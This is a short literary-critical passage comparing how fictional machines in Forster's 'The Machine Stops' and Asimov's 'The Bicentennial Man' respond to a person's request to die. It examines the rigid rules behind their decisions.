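Stories in which a machine considers a person's request to be killed seem to be very rare. E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) comes close. Its character Vashti sometimes asks for euthanasia after giving a bad lecture, and Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of E. M. Forster's 'The Machine Stops'* (2021) takes this as a sign that her life has lost all meaning. The Machine grants euthanasia to some of her friends but always refuses her, because the death rate must not exceed the birth rate.

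Refusing Vashti is probably right. She has no illness, and her disappointment will pass, like that of Singer's lovesick teenager. But the Machine refuses because of the total number of deaths, so it would also refuse a woman who was suffocating if too many others had died that year. In a year with fewer deaths, it would presumably grant Vashti's request after her next bad lecture. Forster mentions the arrangement in a couple of sentences and does not describe anyone who needs euthanasia because of pain.

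Asimov returned to the First Law in "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), in which a patient called Andrew asks a robot surgeon for an operation that will kill him within about a year. The surgeon refuses because it must not harm a human being. Andrew replies that he is a robot too, which removes the surgeon's objection. Andrew wants to die because people will not accept an immortal being as human, not because he is in pain.

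The surgeon is competent and polite, and it considers the request, but its answer depends only on whether the patient is human or a robot. It would refuse a human's request whatever the reason. Because Andrew is a robot, he doesn't need to give a reason, and the surgeon doesn't ask whether he has thought about his decision or might regret it.
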